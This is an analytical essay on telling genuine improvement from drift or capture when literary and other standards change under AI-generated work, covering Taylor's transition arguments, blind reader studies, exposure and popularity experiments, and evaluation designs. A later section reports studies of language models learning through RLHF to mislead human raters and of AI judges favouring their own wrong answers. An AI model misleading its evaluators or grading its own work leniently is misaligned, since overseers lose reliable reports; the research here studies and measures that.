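Taylor develops MacIntyre's idea into what he calls arguments about transitions. He suggests settling a dispute between two positions, X and Y, by judging the move from X to Y. If people can give a convincing account of that move as a gain in understanding, and nobody can give a similarly convincing account of the reverse move, then Y is better than X. This method doesn't require criteria that both sides accept and that favour one of them. People often assume they need such criteria, but in deep disputes they rarely find any. Taylor describes three ways to show that Y is better than X.

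The way to argue for Y over X that is closest to MacIntyre's example is to show that Y makes sense of difficulties that holders of X already admit. Another is to point to a success of Y that holders of X cannot explain away. Aristotelian science aimed to find humanity's place in a meaningful order and gave little importance to controlling nature, so by its standard modern technology would not show that modern science was better. But Aristotelians, like everyone else, already accept that someone who can get things done in a domain must understand something about it. Once modern science had produced so much control, its rivals could no longer treat control as irrelevant. Taylor says the debate would have been a stand-off if the two sides had held it before either had any results.

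In his third kind of argument, we know that a change was an improvement because we know how it came about, without comparing how well X and Y perform. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he sees that people can do both, his doubt disappears. He can be confident in his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he could go back only by becoming confused again. The same is true when someone removes a contradiction or notices a relevant fact they had ignored, since going back would mean repeating the mistake.

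This third kind seems the most useful for art, where success is hard to define. A reader might think a poem is shapeless, then notice that it repeats its opening image in every stanza. She may still dislike the poem, but she cannot sensibly dislike it for being shapeless.

According to Taylor, such arguments show that Y is better than X, but not that Y is correct, and they establish nothing about a third position Z. An argument that smooth endings are better than the ragged endings of 2015 would not show that they are better than endings nobody has tried yet.

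### Five questions for a changed canon

People who want to know whether a new standard corrects an old one could ask the following.

1. Did people who held the old standard complain of a problem with it before the new work became common?
2. Does the new standard solve that problem in a way that they can recognise?
3. Can its supporters explain why the old standard went wrong there and worked well elsewhere?
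4. Could someone give an equally good account of moving back?
5. What did people notice under the old standard that they now miss?

One example from before AI comes from American fiction. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the literary critic Mark McGurl on the slogans of university writing courses. In the 1940s and 1950s the slogan was "Show, don't tell", meaning that writers should convey meaning through actions and images instead of explaining it. In the 1960s and 1970s "Find your voice", a nearly opposite slogan, took over.

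A teacher who believed in showing may well have admired George Eliot, whose narrator often stops the story to tell readers what to think of the characters. The teacher enjoys those passages even though her rule counts them as faults. A colleague who believes in voice can explain that telling is tedious when anyone could have written it, but can be the best part of a novel when the narrator is good company. The colleague can also explain why the rule worked so well in class, since most beginners' explanations are tedious. So far, the change removes an error, because the teacher can't go back to "never tell" without ignoring Eliot again.

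"Find your voice" goes further if it makes a distinctive voice the chief merit of fiction. Someone could give an equally good account of moving back, in which students had been mistaking mannerisms for a voice and wrote better once they forgot about themselves and paid attention to their characters. Because there are good accounts in both directions, this part of the change looks like drift or one of Hume's blameless differences. A sensible teacher would accept that telling can be good and leave open how much voice should count.

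The fifth question gives her a reason to keep some of the old exercises. Students who had to show rather than tell learned to notice when a gesture had already conveyed enough to the reader, and a teacher interested only in voice might never point that out.

Favourable answers to all these questions would show only that the new standard is better, not that it spread because it is better. Calling the change a discovery also requires evidence of what caused it. McGurl connects the slogans with changing beliefs about identity, labour, gender and class. Teachers might have adopted "Find your voice" because of those beliefs, even if nobody had ever thought about George Eliot.

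### Relativists, winners and machine-made histories

In *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that all the evidence a transition argument produces is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. He grants that Taylor's appeal to things all humans share may succeed in Taylor's own example, but denies that it can be generalised. Levy's argument has force in Joe's case. Joe's new view feels like a gain to him, but perhaps any settled view feels that way to the person who has just adopted it.

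Taylor admits that some disputes between very different cultures may have no rational solution, and that we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs. He advises trying the arguments case by case. Two generations of magazine editors have far more in common than Taylor has with the Aztecs, so they are more likely to find an error that both can recognise. Even if relativism is true, such an argument still answers the earlier editors' question by showing that they are wrong by their own standards.

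The charge that winners write the history is more troubling in practice. Taylor himself considers the sceptic's question about the earlier science: was it really shown to be inferior, "or did its protagonists just die off?" MacIntyre thinks the winners were wrong in at least one case. Lutz describes his view that Catholic thought declined when the ideas of Duns Scotus and William of Ockham displaced those of Thomas Aquinas, although the leading thinkers of the time saw the change as an improvement. But Lutz adds that this is how the change looks to a Thomist, which MacIntyre was; a follower of Scotus would describe it differently.

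The best protection is to hear from people who hold the old standard while some of them are still around. An account of progress is more credible if they accept it, or if they described the problem in letters and reviews before anyone offered the solution. These records need some care, because literary history is so large that somebody has complained about almost everything. It is important to check whether people complained about ragged endings more often than about smooth ones.

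AI makes the problem worse because it can write a persuasive history of progress for any change. Asked to defend smooth endings, a language model can find critics who disliked ambiguity, argue that modernist writers confused difficulty with depth, and conclude that smooth endings keep the best of both sides. It could defend ragged endings equally well. Such accounts used to take a scholar years, and that effort alone kept most bad changes from getting a persuasive one. Now that they take little effort, a fluent account is hardly evidence that a change is an improvement.

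The same ability makes Taylor's comparison easier. Editors can ask the model for the best case for moving back, written at the same length and with the same care. If the two cases are equally fluent, readers can set fluency aside and compare the claims that differ. For example, one case might rest on fifty reviews from the 1990s that anyone can look up, and the other on a claim about what readers had always secretly wanted.

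### Asking people which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect judgements about transitions on a larger scale. They wanted a way to decide which values an AI should follow, and drew on Taylor's idea that moral learning is a series of gains that people can defend one at a time.

They first had to define a value. Words like "honesty" are too vague, because two people who both care about honesty may attend to different things. In their method, a chatbot interviews people about choices they have made and records what they paid attention to. It keeps only the considerations that matter to the person for their own sake and puts them on a "values card". Honesty can then appear as several distinct values. On one card it means watching for doubts about one's own claims, and on another, noticing how the listener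 could misinterpret one's words.

Participants then say which of two values is wiser in a particular context. A value counts as wiser if people who have learned to choose by it no longer need the other one in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. Each judgement becomes an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, and together the arrows form what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph. They use the graph instead of just counting which value is most popular because averaging would discard what people have learned.

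The researchers tested the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, one of them about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not chosen experts in advance.

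That last result suggests that ordinary people can sometimes recognise a better-informed view, which is encouraging for anyone looking for Hume's judges. The two percentages are less informative, because they show that people accepted the process, which they may do even when it leads them to the wrong answer.

The method is also vulnerable to persuasive stories, because participants judged each transition with the help of a machine-generated story that presented it as a plausible gain. Researchers applying the method to a changed canon could address this by reversing the story for a random half of the participants. Suppose 80 percent of editors accept a story in which a colleague learns to value smooth endings over ragged ones, and 75 percent of another group accept the reverse. Nearly all of the 80 percent then reflects the storyteller's skill, and only the five-point difference is evidence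 for smooth endings. If 30 percent had accepted the reverse story, the difference would be 50 points.

A large difference would show that these editors see the change as running in one direction. They could still be wrong, since captured editors might all see it the same way, so it would be wise to include some editors whose taste formed before the change.

The cards may be useful even without the graph. If editors of different generations recorded what they look for when they judge an ending, they might find that "satisfying" used to mean that the ending changed how they saw the opening, and now means that it answers every question.

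### What blind readers prefer

Blind comparisons, in which readers choose the better of two passages without knowing who wrote them, seem to offer a way to avoid all this argument. In a widely discussed early study from 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people with little expertise in poetry to tell poems by ten well-known poets from imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The participants were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and other readers rated the AI poems more highly on average. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence.

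That left open what trained readers would say. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, and three language models did the same, given the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 of these authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages, though the writers never judged their own.

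The paper reports most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They match its percentages only as the square of ordinary odds:

odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

where *p* is the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. For general readers and the fine-tuned model, the ratio was 5.42. That sounds like a preference of more than five to one, but it corresponds to 70 percent. Converted in this way, the results for writing quality are as follows.

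| Share choosing the AI passage | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

General readers therefore slightly preferred the AI passages from the start, while trained writers preferred them only after fine-tuning, partly because it removed habits, such as clichés, that had put the writers off. An AI-text detector flagged 97 percent of the earlier AI passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

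The writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. The paper measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the fine-tuned passages, kappa was 0.67 among the writers and 0.12 among the general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI, this means two writers would pick the same passage from a pair about 84 percent of the time, and two general readers about 63 percent. The writers evidently thought the AI had clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others, while the general readers leaned towards the AI without agreeing much about where it was better.

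Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper on the same experiment also reports the reasons people gave. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One of them, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. The writers gave longer explanations and pointed to particular lines, images and shifts in a narrator's point of view. They often noticed the same features independently.

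By Hume's criteria, the writers are the better judges, at least in delicacy and practice. But their agreement isn't quite the joint verdict he had in mind, because they had similar training, and people who learned to admire the same things will agree about them whether or not those things are good. One of the writers said that many students on these courses "have the same canon", and another compared the uniform voice of AI with the uniformity that the courses encourage.

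### What the preference shows

The experiment is good evidence that AI can meet an existing standard in a short passage. The writers formed their taste mainly on human books, so their choices are unlikely to reflect a taste acquired from years of reading AI prose. But the AI was imitating those same books, and no standard had changed. Writing a convincing paragraph in Marilynne Robinson's style does not show anyone a better way to write, and readers can prefer it to a student's paragraph without having been captured.

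The human writers were also at a disadvantage because they were imitating someone else, and nobody compared the AI with the original authors. Each fine-tuned model produced only one passage, which readers compared with three human ones, so the result rests on 30 AI passages. And 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can develop a character or build to a convincing ending.

Length may matter a great deal. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports a study in which keen readers of fiction compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts. The readers found the AI versions readable and could not reliably identify them, but still preferred the human ones. The AI translations also varied more in quality within a book. Every automatic measure in the study, including ratings by AI judges, favoured the AI versions, so a publisher relying on them would have chosen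 the translations that readers liked less. Translation is a different task from writing fiction, but the result fits Hume's warning about beauties that please at first.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. The large sample makes that figure precise, but it doesn't show whether readers would have the same preference after a whole book. The quiz also hid who wrote each passage, so it doesn't settle how people would respond to published AI work, although *Know Your Author* (2026) found that author labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short fiction.

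We can learn only a little about quality from a bare preference, but more from the reasons behind it, because other people can examine them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers a few weeks later, showed them AI passages they had preferred to other writers' work, and read their own explanations back to them. Some writers then changed their idea of good writing.

One writer said that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Taylor's third argument needs this kind of reason, because the writer already valued originality and now says they overlooked it. Others now said that the value of writing lies in the process of producing it, or in the human experience behind it, rather than in the finished text. This doesn't correct anything they had said about the passages, though it may be a sensible view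 of why people should write. If a writer who now values process would still admire a great novel after learning that its author had dashed it off for money, that writer is applying the new standard only to machines.

Even the first writer had a motive to find fault with the passage, having just learned that a machine wrote it. Someone could easily check this by giving the writer new pairs of passages, with the authors hidden again, and asking which passage in each pair is more original.

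## Finding out why the judges changed their minds

People can give honest reasons for a new preference and be wrong about what caused it. Few players in the picture-guessing game noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary, and those who came to prefer "mug" to "cup" would probably have said that it was the better word. To find out what changed a judge's mind, researchers have to vary the possible causes one at a time and see whether the preference changes.

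### How much a change of opinion proves

A change of opinion is evidence of improvement only to the extent that the change would have been less likely without improvement. If editors would have come to like smooth endings whether or not those endings were better, the fact that editors now like them is no evidence that they are better.

Suppose 100 practices have each met a new kind of work, and the new work is better in 50 of them. The judges come to prefer it with probability 0.9 where it is better and, because they see so much of it, with probability 0.6 where it isn't. Judges will then change their minds in 45 practices where the work is better and in 30 where it isn't. Someone who knows only that the judges changed their minds should be 45/75, or 60 percent, confident that the new work is better, which is not much more than the 50 percent they started with.

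Now suppose we also ask a panel of judges who have seen almost none of the new work, and we hide who made each piece. They prefer the new work with probability 0.7 if it is better and 0.1 if it is not. On average they will agree with the practice in 31.5 of the 45 cases and 3 of the 30, so their agreement raises confidence to 31.5/34.5, or about 91 percent. The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the work is better ÷ its probability if the work is not better)

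The practice's own change of mind multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the panel's agreement multiplies them by 7.

The panel's agreement is evidence this strong only if its verdict is independent of the practice's, except that both depend on how good the work is. If the panel had been reading AI-assisted stories for years without knowing it, its chance of preferring work that was no better might be 0.5 instead of 0.1. Its agreement would then raise confidence to only 68 percent.

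A practice can be 91 percent confident that the new work is better and still have reason to think that it was lucky rather than that it discovered this. Of the 50 practices with better work, 45 changed their standard, but 30 would have done so anyway, because judges change their standard 60 percent of the time even when there is no improvement. Assuming that better work never puts judges off, only the other 15 changed because the work was better. So among the 75 practices whose judges changed their minds, 15, or 20 percent, made a discovery. Among those where the blind panel agreed, the share is 30 percent.

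It could make a discovery more likely next time by lowering the 0.6 chance that its judges will come to like new work that is no better. First it has to find out why that chance is so high.

### Familiarity

People often come to like something more after seeing it repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, Cutting (2003) asked whether this effect helps keep famous paintings famous. He took 66 works from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with another picture by the same artist, of a similar date, style and subject. To estimate how often people had seen each picture, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and counted 4,232 appearances of the pictures in 980 books.

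Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that appeared in more books. Their preferences did not depend on which pictures they recognised, so they were not simply choosing the ones they knew to be famous. Children's preferences were unrelated to how often the pictures appeared. For example, Cézanne's *The Hanged Man's House* appeared 165 times and a matching farmyard scene 30 times. In one of the studies, 76 percent of adults preferred the Cézanne, compared with 28 percent of children.

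This fits the idea that exposure creates preferences, but publishers may also print the better pictures more often, and adults may see merits that children miss. Cutting addressed this by controlling the exposure himself. He briefly showed psychology students some of the lesser-known paintings, and they came to like them more. But the paintings were by major Impressionists, so the students may have been noticing real qualities they had missed at first.

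Aaron Meskin and three other philosophers therefore repeated the exercise with paintings they considered bad. They used landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work one reviewer called a kitsch crime against aesthetics, and by the Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, people liked the Kinkades less after repeated exposure and the Millais paintings more. In their own summary, quoted in Improbable Research's *"Mere Exposure to Bad Art" and The Museum of Bad Art* (2013), the philosophers claim only that exposure to bad art "makes people like it less".

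If that is right, familiarity isn't always a bias, because seeing a picture again gives people another chance to find out what is wrong with it. But the philosophers' choice of paintings weakens the result. In a post for Oxford University Press, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) say that they first considered other paintings as examples of bad art, but dropped the ones that "grew on" them, reasoning that bad paintings should have become less likeable. Excluding those paintings biases the experiment towards finding that bad art gets worse with exposure. The study also compared only two painters, and people may tire of Kinkade for reasons that don't apply to bad art in general.

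Magazines could run a better version on their own trainees. They would randomly assign each trainee to read 40 stories with smooth endings, 40 stories with ragged endings, or 40 essays. All the trainees would then choose between the same pairs of new stories, without being told where the stories came from. Here are two invented sets of results.

| Trainees had read | Share choosing the smooth ending, first case | Share choosing the smooth ending, second case |
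|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50% | 50% |
| Smooth endings | 65% | 65% |
| Ragged endings | 35% | 60% |

In the first case, each style gained 15 points from being read, and the trainees would have come to like whichever kind the magazine gave them. In the second, even people who had read only ragged endings moved toward smooth ones, which familiarity cannot explain. They may have learned what ragged endings do badly or grown tired of them, so the magazine should ask them again after they have read neither kind for a few months.

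### Popularity

Judges also see what other judges have chosen. To measure how much this matters, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Visitors saw only the downloads from their own world, where every song started with zero downloads.

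The eight worlds ended up with different hits, which wouldn't have happened if the best songs had simply won. The songs that did best among visitors who chose independently rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs were also further ahead of the rest in all eight worlds than among the independent visitors. In a second experiment the site listed songs in order of downloads, which made their popularity more noticeable, and the results became more unequal and harder to predict.

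A real practice has only one history, and people looking back on it usually find reasons why the winner had to win. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this inevitability is an illusion. Within any one world, visitors seemed to agree about which songs were good, and only a comparison with the other worlds showed how much of that agreement was luck.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later reversed the popularity rankings in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversed ranking as a whole did not become real, partly because the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

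Magazines could use the same design for a changed standard. They could divide new editors into separate groups, show each editor only their own group's choices, and start half the groups with a story with a smooth ending at the top of the list and half with a ragged one. Early popularity probably decided the matter if most groups stuck with the kind of ending they started with, but it did not if every group ended up favouring smooth endings. The more groups a style wins without a head start, the less its success in the real world probably depended on one.

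This design does not detect influences that all the groups share. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success among visitors who chose independently, and they note that this measure reflects the tastes those visitors brought with them. If all the new editors had grown up reading AI fiction, the groups might agree for that reason alone.

### Tasks where the judge's own answer can be wrong

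Some of the judges are now AI systems. Companies use language models to grade other models, and magazines could use them to sort submissions. If an AI judge rates AI writing above human writing, the standard can shift even if no person changes their mind.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in *AI-AI Bias*. Their group included Peli Grietzer, who wrote *After Orthogonality*. They asked language models to choose between two products based on their advertisements. Both advertisements described the same product, but a person had written one and an AI the other. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, GPT-4 chose it in 87 or 88 percent of cases, depending on the prompt used to generate the text. Research assistants who did not know who had written which advertisement chose it in 28 percent. The gap was much smaller for summaries of scientific papers, where GPT-4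 chose the AI version in 77 percent of cases and the assistants chose it in 60 percent.

Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models were biased in the first case and leave the second open, because GPT-4 may write better summaries. Their conclusion is sensible, but it relies on a small group of assistants as the measure of quality. A defender of the AI could say that it noticed something in the advertisements that people missed. Settling such an argument requires questions with known answers.

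*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step design to do this with mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks.

1. The judge and another model each answer the same question.
2. The researchers check both answers and keep the pair only if exactly one is right.
3. The judge sees both answers without names and picks the better one or declares a tie. It then does so again with the answers in the opposite order, and if it picks a different answer each time, the researchers record a tie.
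4. The researchers separate the cases where the judge's own answer was right from those where it was wrong.

They then calculate two figures:

deserved share = times the judge picked its own right answer ÷ times it picked its own answer

undeserved rate = times the judge picked its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer was wrong

Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 pairs and wrong in 10, and the judge picks its own answer in 88 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Its deserved share is 88/96, or 92 percent, which looks excellent. But its undeserved rate is 80 percent, meaning it picks its own answer in 80 percent of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

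The real results are similar. On the mathematics problems, the largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, had a deserved share of about 97 percent and an undeserved rate of 86 percent. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better judges of it. But on mathematics and factual questions, they were also more likely to favor their own answers when those answers were wrong.

This is close to a direct test of discovery against capture. Researchers usually can't observe whether judges would have preferred the new work even if it were no better. Here they can, because in some pairs the judge's own answer is worse. A judge whose preference came only from seeing which answer was right would lose that preference in those pairs.

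The undeserved rate also shows that such a judge's vote for its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Even if Qwen2.5-72B always picked its own answer when it was right, its vote would multiply the odds that it was right by only 1/0.86, or 1.16, which raises even odds to 54 percent. The 97 percent is so high mainly because the model's answer was usually right to begin with.

Researchers could put the same question to people by giving mathematicians pairs of proofs, one in the style that AI systems favour but with a hidden error, and one in an older style but correct. If mathematicians who had read many AI proofs chose the faulty one more often than equally skilled colleagues who had read few, their taste for the AI style would be distorting their judgement. In half the pairs, the error should be in the older-style proof instead, to check whether the mathematicians who had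 read many AI proofs are just less careful.

### Is it vanity or confusion?

A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it. It may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and it might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as readily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran the experiments of Chen's group and three others with a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from another model and measured how likely the judge was to choose it over the right answer. Self-preference is then how much more often the judge chooses its own wrong answers than the other model's. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 60 percent of the time and other models' wrong answers 55 percent, its self-preference is 5 points.

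After 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues concluded that only 10.4 percent of the self-preference in the earlier experiments exceeded this control. Some bias remained, especially on factual questions. On those questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65 percent, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On summaries of news stories, however, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Chen and colleagues found that judges favor their own answers less when they reason step by step before deciding, but with the control in place, this reduced the bias in only some models.

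This is a large correction to the evidence that AI judges favor their own answers. It matters less to someone deciding whether to trust their votes, because a judge that picks wrong answers is equally unhelpful whether it can't tell which answer is right or prefers its own. The cause does affect the remedy, since the first kind of judge needs replacing with a more capable one and the second with one from another company. The control may also remove too much. The substitute answers came from other language models, so the control would cancel out a general preference for the way such models write, and that preference could still capture a practice.

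The models in these experiments are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether answers met simple criteria that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On programming tests, GPT-5 was right in 97 percent of its verdicts, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Part of this may be confusion again, since GPT-5 probably can't spot the bugs it leaves in its own code. On the simpler criteria, most judges favoured themselves only slightly. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias without removing it.

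### Comparing judges when nobody knows the answer

Most practices need a test that works without an answer key. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer the researchers calculated

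bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is 2. Because everyone ranks the same answer, an author doesn't appear biased just for having written a good one.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, even though it ranked its own answers above 99 percent of its rivals', because the judges as a group also ranked its answers best. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers came fourth overall, and it placed them almost three places higher than the others did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. The judges must therefore be responding mostly to something in the answers,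 such as their style or reasoning, so hiding the names would not protect a practice from this bias.

A model might rank its own answer higher because it understands that answer better. Doctors have not finished checking the rankings, so nobody yet knows which judges' rankings are closer to good medicine. Comparing the judges with one another also cannot detect a preference they all share. In the same data, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, and the comparison cannot show whether longer answers deserved the better rank.

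Literary magazines could do the same with people. Three groups of editors, one trained on AI fiction, one on older fiction and one on translations, could each submit their favourite new stories and then rank the whole collection blind. If only one group ranked its own selections far above where the other two placed them, its training would be the first thing to investigate.

### Approval without correctness

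Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches the model to produce answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. A model trained this way could learn to give answers that seem right but aren't. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that people approved of a model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after this training, although the answers were hardly more correct.

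*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the result. They point out that the software cut the stories so short that the model could not have answered 86 to 88 percent of the questions about them, and that the program rating its answers was not given the stories. They reran one of the three settings with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, and training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive for a model to mislead people, but the 2024 experiment is now poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

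Human judges can learn from their correction. The model learned to be persuasive when neither it nor its rater could find out what was true. An editor with three minutes per story is in a similar position. A magazine could have its editors judge the same pairs of stories twice, once at their usual speed and once with an afternoon for each pair. If their preference for AI stories shrinks with more time, those stories probably make a better first impression than their quality justifies. If it grows, the editors have been underrating them.

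### Marking work down because a machine made it

People can also underrate work because AI made it. In experiments with paintings, music and writing, they have often rated the same piece lower when they believed a machine had made it, though the recent study of author labels on short fiction found no reliable difference. Where this bias exists, it can hide a real improvement, just as familiarity can make a change seem like an improvement when it isn't.

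To detect it, researchers can show each reader a story with a randomly chosen label, so that both kinds of work appear under both labels. Suppose the average ratings out of ten are as follows.

| | Labelled as human work | Labelled as AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Written by AI | 7.0 | 6.2 |

Under either label, the AI stories score 0.5 higher than the human ones. The AI label lowers scores by 0.8 for human and AI stories alike, which more than cancels that difference. If every label had been true, the magazine would have seen only the 6.5 and the 6.2, and would have concluded that people write slightly better stories. Since half the labels are false, the researchers should tell the readers so afterwards.

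A practice's rejection of new work is evidence against the work only if good work would have been less likely to be rejected. Suppose that judges who dislike AI reject its work with probability 0.95 when it is no better than the old and 0.8 when it is better. If we start out 50 percent confident that the work is better, their rejection lowers our confidence only to 46 percent. If the blind panel from the start of this section also rejects the work, our confidence falls to 22 percent. Whether the verdict is acceptance or rejection, a few judges who don't know whether AI made the work provide stronger evidence than a whole profession that does know.

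Readers may still guess who wrote a story when the label is hidden. A reader who thinks that every smooth ending comes from a chatbot will apply the penalty without any label, and may also apply it to stories written by people. Asking readers afterwards who they think wrote each story, and leaving out the ones who guessed AI, could discard honest low ratings, since readers may guess AI *because* they disliked the story. Assigning labels at random avoids the problem, at least for readers who believe the labels.

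AI judges respond to labels too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a bias in both directions, so replacing prejudiced readers with a language model would not eliminate label bias.

Some of the penalty may be fair. Readers of a war memoir lose something real if its author wasn't in the war. A patient who can't check a piece of medical advice may reasonably want to know who gave it. Asking for ratings of particular qualities helps separate these reasons from prejudice. Readers who learn that a machine wrote a memoir may be right to say that it means less to them, but they are wrong if they also say that its dialogue has become wooden, because the dialogue is the same.

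The penalty can change a standard as well as protect one. Just as podcast speakers came to avoid "delve", writers might give up smooth endings, including the good ones, so they don't sound like a machine. Their standard would then depend on what AI happens to do well, as a captured standard does, but it would shift away from what AI does rather than toward it.

### Which test for which cause

Most of these tests need no outside check. They can show that something other than quality influenced the judges, and roughly how strongly, but not that the new work is worse. The other two tests can measure how often judges prefer work that is definitely wrong, but they need an outside check, which a practice such as poetry doesn't have.

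| Possible cause | Symptom | Test | Needs an outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | People come to like whichever style they have read most | Assign reading at random, then compare blind choices | No |
| Popularity | Separate groups settle on different favourites | Let each group see only its own choices, and vary the early leader | No |
| An AI judge's taste for its own work | It ranks its answers higher than other judges rank the same answers | Have every judge rank every answer blind | No |
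| An AI judge's loyalty to its own mistakes | It prefers its wrong answer to a right one | Use questions with known answers, with another model's wrong answer as a control | Yes |
| Training on approval | Approval rises and correctness does not | Count how often judges approve of wrong answers before and after training | Yes |
| Work that suits hurried judges | The preference shrinks when judges take longer | Have the same judges decide quickly and then slowly | No |
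| Dislike of AI | The same work gets a lower rating with an AI label | Assign true and false labels at random | No |

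## Deciding when the evidence stays divided

A magazine may run every test it can and still be only 60 percent confident that smooth endings are better, which is the most that the judges' change of mind alone could justify in the example of the 100 imaginary practices. Its editors still have to choose stories for the next issue. How confident they need to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

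### How much confidence is enough

Let *p* be the probability that the new standard is better. Let *A* be the cost of accepting it when it is not better, and *R* the cost of rejecting it when it is. Acceptance has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejection has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Acceptance is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*, which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

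Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two formulas match when *R* replaces *B* and *A* replaces *H*, because a practice loses the benefit if it rejects a better standard and suffers the harm if it accepts a worse one.

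Suppose that either mistake does one unit of damage every five years. If the magazine wrongly keeps its old standard, it can reconsider in five years, so *R* is 1. If it wrongly adopts the new standard permanently, the change may take twenty years to undo, so *A* is 4. The threshold is then 4/5, or 80 percent. If the magazine instead adopts the standard on trial and can actually go back after five years, *A* falls to 1 and the threshold to 50 percent.

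| Choice | Expected cost at 60% confidence | Expected cost at 91% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| Adopt on trial | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Keep the old standard | 0.60 | 0.91 |

At 60 percent, the editors should try the new standard but not adopt it permanently. At 91 percent, the figure that a blind panel's agreement supported, permanent adoption would be better than refusal, but a trial would still have the lowest expected loss.

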